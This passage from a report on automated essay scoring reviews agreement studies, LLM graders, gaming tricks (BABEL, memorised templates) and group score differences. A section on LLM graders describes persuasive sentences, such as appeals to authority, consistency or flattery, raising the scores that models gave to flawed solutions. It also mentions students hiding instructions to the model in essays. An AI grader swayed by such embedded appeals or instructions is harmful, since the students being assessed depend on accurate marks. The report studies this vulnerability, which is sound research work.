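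Les Perelman of MIT argued in 2013 that the data did not support the claim. His main objection, in a critique republished as *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024), was that the study never defined the writing ability it was supposed to measure. Half of the responses were single paragraphs about a reading passage rather than essays, and raters had not scored them for writing at all. Perelman also objected that Shermis and Hamner calculated reliability differently for people and machines, which favoured the machines on half of the sets of responses, and that they ran no overall significance test. With nine engines and so many comparisons, at least one machine was bound to beat the human figure by chance.

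The complaint about writing ability applies to agreement studies in general. In the validity argument, agreement with human raters supports the first claim, that the essay merits its score under the rubric. Even perfect agreement cannot show that the rubric captures writing ability or that students with a given score belong in a given class.

Researchers still use the competition's essays to compare engines, but Wilkens and colleagues complain that most studies use no other essays and report only one statistic.

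### Two raters as the benchmark

A figure for human–machine agreement means little without the figure for two human raters scoring the same essays. A machine can exceed human–human agreement because both raters' scores contain random error. If the raters' errors are independent, the machine will be closer to each rater than they are to each other whenever its typical error is smaller than a single rater's. An engine trained on many raters' scores can achieve this fairly easily, because the raters' individual quirks largely cancel out in training. An engine that exceeds human–human agreement has therefore outperformed a single rater, which is easier than outperforming a panel. Some of its advantage may also come from bunching its scores in the middle.

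The comparison also depends on what counts as the correct score. Wilkens and colleagues show this with their French certification test, which places candidates on a six-level scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They trained eight engines based on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, and first tested them on held-out portions of the main collection of 27,683 essays. The correct scores for those essays came mostly from the same two raters whom the researchers were comparing with the engines. They then tested the best engine of each of four types on 961 new essays, each with a reference score based on 9 to 55 raters.

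| | Engines | Individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Main collection: QWK | 0.88–0.89 | 0.91 |
| Main collection: exact agreement | 54–60% | 75% |
| New essays: QWK | 0.91–0.92 | 0.88–0.89 |
| New essays: exact agreement | 63–67% | 59–65% |

The raters agreed with the reference scores better than the engines did on the main collection and slightly worse on the new essays, because the reference scores were set differently. In the main collection, whenever the two raters agreed, their shared score became the reference score, so both matched it automatically. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with each other was only 0.83. On the 791 essays where they were two levels apart, their QWK with the reference score fell to 0.66, while the engines stayed above 0.80. The comparison is fairer on the new essays, where no single rater had much influence on the reference score.

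The engines' success on new essays also gives some support to the second claim in the validity argument, that a student would get about the same score on another occasion or from another scorer. That support is mostly limited to this exam, because the new essays came from it and the researchers chose them to represent its usual candidates. Wilkens and colleagues cite earlier work in which QWK was 0.225 lower for a model not built for the particular question.

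Even the best engine put one in three new essays at the wrong level, though nearly always an adjacent one. Human raters also disagreed on many of these essays. Their exact agreement averaged 78% on essays that all four engines scored correctly and 63% on those that all four scored incorrectly. But some errors were ones a person would be unlikely to make. For example, raters placed certain badly misspelt essays at B1 for their fluency and syntax, while the best engine placed them at A1, two levels lower.

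### Sixty-five studies of LLMs

Most recent research concerns LLMs that are prompted but not fine-tuned. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025, selected from 248 abstracts. Each study used a generative LLM to rate essays and reported at least one numerical measure of agreement with human scores. The review excludes fine-tuned models such as BERT. Nearly half of the 65 studies were preprints or conference papers.

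QWK ranged from −0.10, which is worse than chance, to 0.97. After excluding values below 0.10 and above 0.90, Li and colleagues put the typical range at about 0.30 to 0.80, and correlations fell in the same range. They call this moderate to good agreement, using a general-purpose scale on which anything above 0.60 is good. Most of that range is below 0.70, the usual minimum QWK for high-stakes tests.

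Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because the studies used different statistics and some reported only their best result. This selective reporting probably makes the range look better than it should. The range also lacks matching figures for agreement between human scorers, so a QWK of 0.60 may reflect a poor machine scorer in one study and a question on which human scorers agree no better in another.

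Part of the variation comes from the model, with GPT-4 usually outperforming GPT-3.5. The prompt can matter just as much. In a study by Masikisiki and colleagues, ChatGPT's QWK was 0.14 when the prompt described the rubric and the score levels, and 0.53 when it also included sample essays from low to high scores. The same addition raised the QWK of Bard, an early Google chatbot, from −0.10 to 0.32.

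Agreement also depends on the task. Correlations range from 0.17, when GPT-3.5 scored the mechanics of student essays, to 0.91, when GPT-4 scored physics essays with a detailed rubric and the researchers averaged several runs.

Agreement also tended to be higher on standard public collections, such as the ASAP essays, than on smaller sets of classroom writing. This may be because professional raters using a well-tested rubric are easier to predict than teachers. The ASAP essays have also been online for years, so an LLM's training data may include some of them along with their scores. The classroom results are therefore a better guide to how a model will do on a school's own students' work.

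These patterns come from studies that differed in many ways at once, so they don't isolate causes. Coverage is also patchy, with 32 studies using GPT-4 and 22 using GPT-3.5, both now old, and only three focusing on elementary school children. Direct comparisons with trained engines help, and in Plasencia-Calaña's comparison, the engines trained on scored essays were more accurate than GPT-4o-mini.

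### Ten LLMs and two human raters

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, provide the human baseline that many studies lack. Thirty American college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories and two emails for AP Chinese exam questions. Two certified raters and ten LLMs scored all 120 responses from 0 to 6. The oldest LLM was ChatGPT 3.5, and the newest were Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Rater 1 had prepared the LLMs with the rubric and scored sample responses. The table gives QWK for three of the models, first with Rater 1 and then with Rater 2.

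| Task | Human–human | ChatGPT 4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, 2021 | 0.68 | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.71, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Story, 2022 | 0.57 | 0.53, 0.39 | 0.66, 0.57 | 0.32, 0.20 |
| Email, 2021 | 0.68 | 0.74, 0.48 | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.29, 0.14 |
| Email, 2022 | 0.87 | 0.87, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.62 |

On every task, at least one LLM agreed with one of the raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. But with ten models and two raters, there were twenty comparisons per task that could beat the human figure, on only 30 responses, so Perelman's point about luck applies again. No model was consistently the best. When the raters and models separately scored how well students had completed the task, the two raters agreed with each other more closely than any LLM agreed with either of them.

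Jiao and colleagues also measured how harsh each scorer was, using a statistical model that separates the scorer's severity from the student's ability and the difficulty of the task:

ln(probability of score *k* ÷ probability of score *k* − 1) = ability − severity − difficulty − threshold for score *k*

Severity averages zero across the twelve scorers, and positive values mean harsher than average. For overall scores, Gemini 2.0 was by far the harshest at 1.25, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 0.50. ChatGPT 3.5 was the most lenient LLM at −0.37, and the two human raters were at −0.20 and −0.81. For the same student and task, the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores were nearly eight times as great with the more lenient human as with Gemini 2.0 (*e* to the power of 2.06, the difference in their severity). They were almost twice as great with that human as with the other, although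 both were certified for the exam.

The better LLMs scored about as consistently as the human raters. Jiao and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which here is high if a scorer ranks the students similarly on all four tasks. Alpha was 0.81 for ChatGPT 4o and 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 for the humans, but Gemini 2.0's alpha was only 0.35.

The researchers saw no clear sign that the LLMs crowded their scores into the middle of the scale. If anything, the two humans did so slightly when they gave overall scores. The evidence for this is indirect because the humans' scores varied less than expected around the statistical model's predictions, which can also happen when a rater is unusually accurate.

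### University essays in 2026

Studies of university marking have found a different pattern in the middle of the scale. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the report of a project led from Cambridge, covers Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were current in spring 2026. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays submitted for formal assessment at three British universities. They tried 27 prompts on each model, chose the best using a fifth of the essays, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

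| University | Same degree class as human mark | Average difference, out of 100 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

British degree classes are broad bands, such as 60 to 69 for an upper second, so these targets are not demanding. According to OpRaise, the Cambridge QWK is close to what one would expect from two human markers, and the other two are lower. This benchmark is looser than the Chinese study's because it uses the typical agreement between essay markers rather than a second independent mark for each essay.

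The three models agreed with one another much more closely than with people, and every pair had a QWK above 0.74. They were also consistent when the researchers had them mark 100 of the essays again over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. A university that checked one LLM's marks against another's could therefore find close agreement but learn little about whether its own markers would agree.

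All three models gave marks closer to the middle of the scale than human markers did. The spread of their marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times the human spread, depending on the model and university. On average, each model gave several points less than the human mark when that mark was 75, and several points more when it was 50. The researchers tried telling the models what distribution of marks to expect and warning them about the bias, but even the best prompts did not remove it.

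AI models also tended to give higher marks than humans in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), the research behind Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, two OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, each marked 50 first-year bioscience essays under four kinds of instruction, producing eight sets of marks. The human average was 66.1. Seven of the eight machine averages were higher, six of them by a statistically significant margin of up to 7.3 points. The eighth was 3.6 points lower.

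The headline is right about the averages, but the machine marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above. An essay with a human mark of 50 would be expected to get about 66 from the machines, and one with a human mark of 80 about 67, so the models barely distinguished weak essays from excellent ones.

Some of this gap is an artefact, because only one person marked each essay and some of the very low marks came from harsh markers. Suppose 60% of the variation in single marks reflects quality that other markers would agree on. An essay marked 50, which is 16 points below average, would then deserve about 56, and a perfect marker would seem 6 points too generous. The machine scores were 16 points above the human mark, so chance in the human marks could explain part of the gap but not most of it.

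### Why some studies find machines harsh and others lenient

Automated scores are harsh or lenient only relative to the human scores they are compared with. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, most of the LLMs gave lower scores than the two AP Chinese raters, so they look severe. The same machine scores would have looked lenient if the two raters had been stricter.

A prompted LLM's severity can also shift with details that seem trivial. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 points below the human marker when Kay and colleagues gave it only the rubric and an essay, but 7.3 points above when they gave it the same rubric and fed it the essays one after another in a single chat. They suspect that its scores drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they did not test this. GPT-4o mostly scored higher than the human marker in their study, but it scored lower than human raters on school essays in a study at ETS.

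When a model squeezes marks towards the middle, it raises the average of a weak class and lowers that of a strong one, so it can look lenient in one place and harsh in another. In OpRaise's data, the models and human markers agreed on average at a mark somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. At a university where most students score above that, the models are likely to give lower marks than human markers would, even if a study elsewhere found the same models lenient.

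## Can a student gain marks without writing better?

Agreement studies mostly use essays by students who were trying to write well, but critics worry about students who know what the engine measures and write to suit it. They argue that engines reward features that accompany good writing, such as length, rare words and clean grammar, but don't detect whether an essay makes sense, is true or is well argued.

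The builders of the older engines largely accept this description. Attali and Burstein write that such systems don't understand essays as people do, and Aull cites ETS researchers who acknowledge that the systems don't explicitly evaluate reasoning, evidence or accuracy. The dispute is about how much a student can gain from this and how many students try.

### Why a good predictor can stop working

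Attali and Burstein write that a score based on essay length alone agrees with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but that such a system is clearly not valid. Length would stop predicting human scores if weaker writers also wrote long essays.

Suppose a class has 50 strong writers and 50 weak ones. Forty of the strong writers and ten of the weak ones write long essays, so 80% of long essays come from strong writers. An engine trained on these essays will reward length, usually correctly. The next year, 20 more of the weak writers learn to pad their essays. Now only 57% of long essays come from strong writers, but the engine gives the same credit for length as before. The developers could retrain it on the new essays to reduce the weight on length, but strong writers who had a lot to say would then get less credit for their long essays.

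This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. Last year's agreement figures were correct for last year's essays, but they don't reveal this problem in new essays.

When students aren't trying to trick the engine, the features it measures do carry information about their writing. ETS compared the scores of an early version of e-rater with other evidence about the writing of some 1,700 prospective graduate students. The engine's scores correlated with that evidence a little less strongly than a single human rater's did. The correlation with the grades trained raters gave to samples of the students' undergraduate writing was 0.24 for the engine and 0.31 for the human rater. For grades in writing courses, the figures were 0.27 and 0.29.

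### The 2001 challenge

ETS also tested e-rater against people who were trying to fool it. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts, including linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, to answer questions from the GRE, the graduate admissions test. The experts first received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for. For each question, they were to write one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, then scored the essays from 1 to 6.

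The 27 writers produced 63 essays. Of the 30 that they expected to score too high, 26 got a higher score from e-rater than the readers' average. Six of those were only half a point too high, which means little when the two readers gave identical scores just 52% of the time. But 20 were at least a point too high, including eight that were too high by two points or more. Making e-rater score an essay too low was harder, and the writers managed it in 10 of 24 attempts. Over the whole set, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other, while e-rater's correlated at only about 0.4 with either reader's.

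The crudest tricks were the most effective at getting e-rater to overrate an essay. Writers repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few new key words and the remaining sentences in a different order. Other writers rambled or argued illogically but used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences, and e-rater overrated their essays too.

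The participants were briefed experts, so the results show what was possible, not how often real candidates did it. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if used alone in a high-stakes test. ETS added filters, which it calls advisories, to later versions. Some detect repetition, and others essays that share very little vocabulary with the question. In high-stakes tests, flagged essays typically go to a human rater.

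The other safeguard is a human score for every essay. According to ETS's 2014 compendium of GRE research, the GRE uses e-rater only to check the human score. If the two disagree, a second person reads the essay, and the reported score comes entirely from people, so fooling e-rater earns no marks and can at best avoid a second reading. However, ETS's website in 2020, as Perelman quotes it, said that the test averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree, which would let a candidate who fools e-rater gain up to half of whatever gap ETS tolerates between them.

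### BABEL

In 2014 Les Perelman and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built a program called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. It takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of fluent nonsense full of long, rare words. One begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life," and also includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

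Perelman (2020) recalls in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the program took four weeks of weekly meetings to build and that its essays got high scores from all four engines the team could access. Pearson had refused Perelman access to its engine in 2012. To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use ETS's practice website for the GRE and submitted 38 essays. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit. Perelman had reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together.

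Perelman compares the engine to a visitor who sees a room lined with books and assumes the owner is well read. That is usually a fair guess, but an interior decorator may have bought the books for show.

ETS's researchers repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five test tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none of its existing filters flagged any of the essays. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower scores on three of the tasks, but Cahill and colleagues still considered the scores much higher than the essays deserved.

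They explain that BABEL's vocabulary was rarer than that of any real student's essay. A person would take that as a warning, but e-rater's weighted formula raised the score.

The BABEL essays were so unusual that they were easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a second program to tell them from real essays, using e-rater's features, and it classified all 41,260 essays in the test set correctly. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations. It flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had already given all but one of those the lowest score or no score. ETS could therefore add the filter without much risk to honest candidates.

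Perelman calls this a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. No student can run BABEL in an examination room, and its purpose was to show that meaning didn't affect the score. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write such essays, and they acknowledge that nonsense mixed with reasonable text would be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure, the average relatedness of an essay's words, which separated most BABEL essays from real ones on four of the tasks. On the fifth, where candidates summarise and compare two sources, the values for BABEL and real essays overlapped considerably.

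The filter protects ETS against BABEL but does not fix the underlying weakness. However, BABEL is too extreme to show how much an ordinary candidate could gain. A milder trick had much less effect in a 2014 experiment described by Cahill and colleagues, in which Bejar and others at ETS replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and that a determined candidate could memorise more.

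Engines also differ in how easy they are to fool. In a 2014 study that Cahill and colleagues also describe, Higgins and Heilman tried three tricks on three open-source engines that score short answers: adding length, reusing words from the question and inserting general academic words. Some simple tricks had a large effect, but the effect varied greatly between engines, and an engine's design alone was not enough to predict it.

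### What real test takers do

The best evidence about real candidates comes from the Pearson Test of English (PTE), which people take to qualify for jobs, university places and residency. Many candidates memorise templates, which are ready-made essays with gaps for the topic. One template found online begins, "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge", and continues for a couple of hundred words with a handful of gaps. A template contains the sort of vocabulary, linking phrases and correct grammar that scoring engines reward, and it fits almost any question.

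*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes Pearson's attempt to detect templated essays. The software compares each response with a list of known templates and with the wording of the question, allowing for small changes, to measure how much of the text is the candidate's own. In a test on 106 responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that human experts had labelled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. Some of those it missed used templates that weren't on the list.

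After Pearson released the first version of its detector, the detection rate fell steadily. Samant and colleagues checked recent responses and social media and found that candidates had switched to new templates, while influencers told their followers that "the algorithm had changed". Each later release raised detections sharply, but they then declined again. Pearson keeps the rates secret, so outsiders can't tell how common memorised essays are or how many marks they have earned. ETS is right that BABEL essays are rare among real candidates, but memorised ones were common enough for Pearson to build a detector and keep updating it.

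### Effects on teaching

Perelman predicts that if machines score important tests, teachers will have students memorise word lists and inflate their prose. According to an annotated bibliography from Cal State LA, two other writing scholars, Herrington and Moran, argue that machine scoring may lead students to believe that surface features matter more than content. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither is supported by a comparison of classrooms with and without machine scoring. The studies Perelman cites are about teaching to tests in general.

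There is firmer evidence that coaches adapt their advice to the scoring engine. The PTE templates are one example. For the GRE, PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* tells candidates that e-rater probably rewards difficult vocabulary, sentence structure and length, and that a long off-topic essay might fool it. It also warns that the human rater is there to prevent this.

Coaching of this kind predates the engines that now score these tests. Perelman quotes a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where the human scorers noticed that a whole batch of students had used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

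Coaching can also improve. Samant and colleagues report that since Pearson released its detector, online videos increasingly tell candidates that a template alone won't get a high score, and that they must address the question and write correct English. This is a company's impression of its own product's effect, with no count of videos, but it suggests that what coaches teach depends partly on which tactics the engine fails to detect.

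### Human raters respond to surface features too

If length alone predicts human scores well, human scores must rise with length. ETS went further and concluded that content was not an important consideration in the human scores on GRE essays. Its researchers had compared versions of e-rater with and without the two features that measure vocabulary specific to the question. Adding them raised the correlation with a human rater's scores from 0.76 to 0.79 for one type of essay and from 0.79 to 0.80 for the other. These results don't support so broad a conclusion, because the two features measure only word choice. A rater could care a great deal about whether an argument holds together, and these features would not detect it.

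Raters also mark down nonstandard English even when the answer is otherwise equivalent, according to research that Aull cites. They can also be slow to recognise a template. When Pearson had two people judge whether each of 4,000 responses was templated, they agreed on only 77%, with a kappa of 0.45. Samant and colleagues explain that raters tend to give the first candidate the benefit of the doubt and become suspicious only after seeing nearly the same words several times. Software has an advantage here because it can search every response for the same phrases.

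Human raters and older engines both tend to give higher marks to long, polished essays. A rater may be too generous to a memorised essay that makes sense, but no competent rater would give a 6 to nonsense about gravity transmitting pendulums, as an older engine might.

### Are LLMs harder to fool?

An LLM can respond to what an essay claims as well as to how it is written, which should make nonsense like BABEL's easier to spot. Whether this amounts to understanding is disputed. *Principles of AI use in marking*, published in January 2026 by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes LLMs as lacking "true semantic understanding". For scoring, the practical test is whether a model's scores fall when someone damages an essay's meaning but keeps its style, and stay the same when someone changes only its presentation.

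*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the second kind of test to solutions to maths problems. Maths suits this test because persuasive wording doesn't change whether a solution is correct. Essays are harder to judge this way, since a student who cites an expert may deserve credit for it. The researchers had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors, added persuasive sentences, and asked 14 LLMs to score them from 0 to 5. The table gives results for four of the models on six sets of problems, or 24 cases for each technique.

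| Technique | What the added sentence does | Cases where the average score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Asks for the writer's effort to count | 23 | 2.3% |
| Consistency | Tells the model it has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.6% |
| Identity | Tells the model that the solution fits its values | 20 | 2.3% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.5% |
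| Flattery | Praises the model's expertise | 16 | 1.2% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.4% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.9% |

These effects are small. A rise of 3.6% on a typical score of 3.5 is about an eighth of a point. The largest was 8%, from an appeal to consistency in work scored by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Appeals to pity lowered the average scores from Qwen 2.5 72B on all six sets. Larger models were not necessarily more resistant, since the appeal to consistency changed that model's scores more than those of the 14-billion-parameter version on every set. Combining techniques increased the effect, and warning the models about persuasion only partly reduced it.

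Perhaps more worrying, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the flawed solutions average scores of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5 even without any persuasion. Some may have deserved partial credit, but averages that high suggest that the scores depended little on whether the reasoning worked. All 14 models are now old, and the results may not carry over to current models or to essays.

No More Marking gives a more optimistic account. The company sells schools an assessment service in which judges choose the better of two pieces of writing. AI now makes about 90% of the judgements and people make the rest. *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), by two of the company's leaders, Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that the AI judges agree with human judges on 82% to 83% of comparisons of creative writing, while two humans agree on about 85%. The AI's results also show children's writing improving quickly at first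 and then more slowly, as earlier research suggests it should.

They take this as evidence that the AI values broadly the same things as people do. But children also tend to write more as they get older, so a judge that always chose the longer piece might produce a similar curve. Length also predicts which pieces people prefer. Christodoulou's own reading of the largest disagreements is better evidence against this explanation, because Christodoulou found that most of them came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

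Christodoulou has also tried to think of a way to get an undeserved top mark from the AI and hasn't found one. This was a thought experiment, though, and her company sells the product. ETS's experience in 2001 suggests that outsiders with a description of the system would test it harder. Christodoulou and Wheadon say that the AI struggles with unusual responses, and they list deliberate attacks and effects on teaching among the things they still have to study.

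Students can also hide instructions to the model in an essay. When a reader asked about pupils who know that AI is judging them, No More Marking replied that its human judges see every piece twice and can report anything odd, and that schools can tell pupils this to deter them.

LLMs may also favour text written by LLMs. Hwang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether they do, because GPT-4o wrote all the solutions. A proper test would check whether an LLM scores AI-written essays higher than student essays with the same human scores.

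Even a scorer with no such preference would give a good mark to a good essay that the student didn't write. In *Beyond Static Scoring*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) propose that the software ask the student questions about the essay, as an examiner would in an oral exam, and revise the score based on the answers. Nine university instructors tried a prototype, but they wrote the essays and answers themselves, so it has not yet been tested on students who submit work they didn't write.

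## Which groups of students do machines score differently from humans?

Memorised essays may also explain one of the largest group differences in the research on machine scoring. On the GRE, e-rater gave applicants from mainland China much higher scores than human raters did, and ETS's researchers suspect that coaching schools had taught them passages to reproduce. Other engines have scored other groups higher or lower than human raters did, and sometimes one engine scores a group higher while another scores the same group lower. In the figures below, a plus sign means that the machine gave higher scores than the human raters, unless noted otherwise.

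### Mainland China and the GRE

The GRE has two writing tasks: an "issue" essay, in which candidates give their view on a general statement, and an "argument" essay, in which they criticise somebody else's reasoning. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) summarise their 2012 study of about 3,000 essays for each task. The average human and e-rater scores were almost identical for most countries, but for issue essays from mainland China, the human average was 3.29 and the e-rater average was 3.74.

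Two larger ETS studies found the same thing, according to Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*. One covered more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, and the difference for issue essays from China was as large as +0.60 standard deviations, six times the usual limit for a group. The other used essays from 2009 and 2010. Its results for issue essays include these:

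| Group | Essays | Human average | e-rater average | Difference (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Tested in Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
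| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

(The original table labels the last column "human minus e-rater", but the averages show that it is the other way round.)

Taiwan and mainland China share a language, but e-rater scored issue essays from Taiwan about as human raters did, and scored argument essays from Taiwan lower than they did. Bridgeman and colleagues therefore looked for a cultural explanation for e-rater's higher scores on mainland Chinese essays. They suggest that coaching schools in mainland China have students memorise long passages of generic, grammatical English. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic and mark it down, but e-rater does not lower the score. The gap between e-rater and human scores for mainland China was smaller on argument essays, which fits this explanation because a memorised passage is harder to work into a critique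 of a particular argument. But the explanation is inferred from averages, and nobody counted the memorised passages.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for causes of the differences in the essays. An earlier version of their study, summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman, found that issue essays from China were longer than average, used rarer words, had higher organisation scores and contained more errors of grammar, usage and mechanics. Five experts then rescored 403 essays for which the scores from e-rater and the original rater differed most, including essays from Taiwan and by African American test takers. The researchers concluded that e-rater penalised language errors too little, gave too much weight to length and occasionally gave too little weight to content.

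They also noticed that people and e-rater combine the evidence differently. Raters seemed to apply if-then rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. Under the invented formula from the worked example of feature-based scoring, a 450-word essay with eight errors per 100 words and an average word length of 4.8 letters gets a 3.9, which rounds to 4, because its length and vocabulary make up for the errors. A rater who believes that no essay with mistakes in nearly every sentence deserves more than a 3 will give it a 3, however long it is.

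These differences don't show up in the correlation between machine and human scores within a group, which would stay the same if the machine added half a point to every essay from that group. In the 2012 study, e-rater's scores for issue essays had a correlation of at least 0.75 with a human rater's in every American gender and ethnic group, higher than the correlation between two human raters.

### African American test takers on the GRE

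E-rater gave African American test takers lower scores, on average, than human raters did. In the 2012 study, their argument essays averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters. In the study of 750,000 essays, the difference was as large as −0.18 standard deviations. The difference was smaller on issue essays, and the −0.09 in the table is just inside the limit.

The reasons are less clear than for China. An engine will underrate good short essays if it overvalues length, and well-argued essays if it undervalues content. Wendler and Bridgeman don't say whether either fault was responsible here.

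ETS had been considering replacing one of the two human raters with e-rater. Because of these group differences, it decided instead to base reported scores only on human ratings, and to have a second person read any essay on which e-rater and the first rater differed by more than half a point. This reduced the savings, since ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to still need a second reading.

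### First languages on the TOEFL

Unlike the GRE, the TOEFL counted e-rater's score. *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, quotes ETS's rule at the time, which was to average one human score with e-rater's unless they were at least 1.5 points apart on a scale of 0 to 5. The post also reports ETS's finding that e-rater scored test takers from China 0.25 standard deviations higher than humans did. E-rater also scored Korean test takers higher, though by less, and scored Arabic and Hindi speakers lower. This account is second-hand, but it implies that half of the TOEFL difference entered the averaged score, whereas the much larger GRE difference did not directly affect candidates' scores.

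The Hechinger Report, a non-profit education news organisation, reports that e-rater also gave TOEFL test takers from Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did. If so, coaching in mainland China can't fully explain the difference.

Some of this pattern appeared in early tests of e-rater. In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (1999), Burstein and Chodorow tested an early version on about 1,100 essays from ETS's Test of Written English. On the two questions, the average differences between e-rater and human scores were +0.03 and +0.12 points for Chinese speakers, −0.16 and −0.15 for Arabic speakers, and −0.26 and −0.38 for Spanish speakers. However, the share of essays that e-rater scored within a point of the human score did not differ significantly between language groups. That share was about 92% overall, compared with the 84% that would result from giving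 every essay a 4.

An LLM has since produced a very different ranking of languages on TOEFL essays. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* tests its fine-tuned Gemma engine on 12,100 other essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. ETS has published only a band for each essay (low, medium or high), so the study compares Gemma's scores for essays in the same band instead of subtracting human scores from machine scores. A positive offset in the table means Gemma scored that language's essays higher than others in their band.

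| First language | Essays that humans rated high | Gemma's offset (SDs within a band) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The other engine gives Chinese and Korean speakers, whom e-rater favoured, lower scores than human raters do, and gives Hindi speakers higher ones. Arabic speakers are the only group that both engines score lower than human raters do.

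The offset can change the band of an essay near a boundary. Of the essays that humans rated high, Gemma put 86% of those by German speakers in the same band but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays that humans rated low, it put 51% of those by speakers of the four European languages in the medium band, compared with 34% of those by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers.

The number of fine-tuning essays from each group doesn't explain the pattern. Korean speakers wrote 56 and Spanish speakers wrote 52, yet the two groups have opposite offsets.

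The offset may not be a bias, since the languages come in nearly the same order in both columns of the table. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and German speakers in it probably cluster near the top, with Japanese speakers lower down. Even an accurate engine would then give the German speakers higher scores. The study acknowledges this and says that only ETS's original scores or a fresh human rating could settle the matter.

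A rough calculation suggests that the width of the bands explains only part of the gap. If true scores in each region followed a bell curve that matched the region's shares of low, medium and high essays, a perfect engine would score European essays in the medium band about 0.1 points higher than East Asian ones. Gemma's gap was 0.33 points. Chance variation in the human ratings would explain some of the remaining difference, but probably not all of it.

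The study also describes work by Liu, Qi and Lu, who studied a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 using 880 essays from the same collection. The model gave higher scores than human raters to all four language groups they tested, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at +0.29 standard deviations. Two LLMs from different companies therefore favoured German speakers, though both studies relied on the same human ratings.

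### GPT-4o and Asian American students

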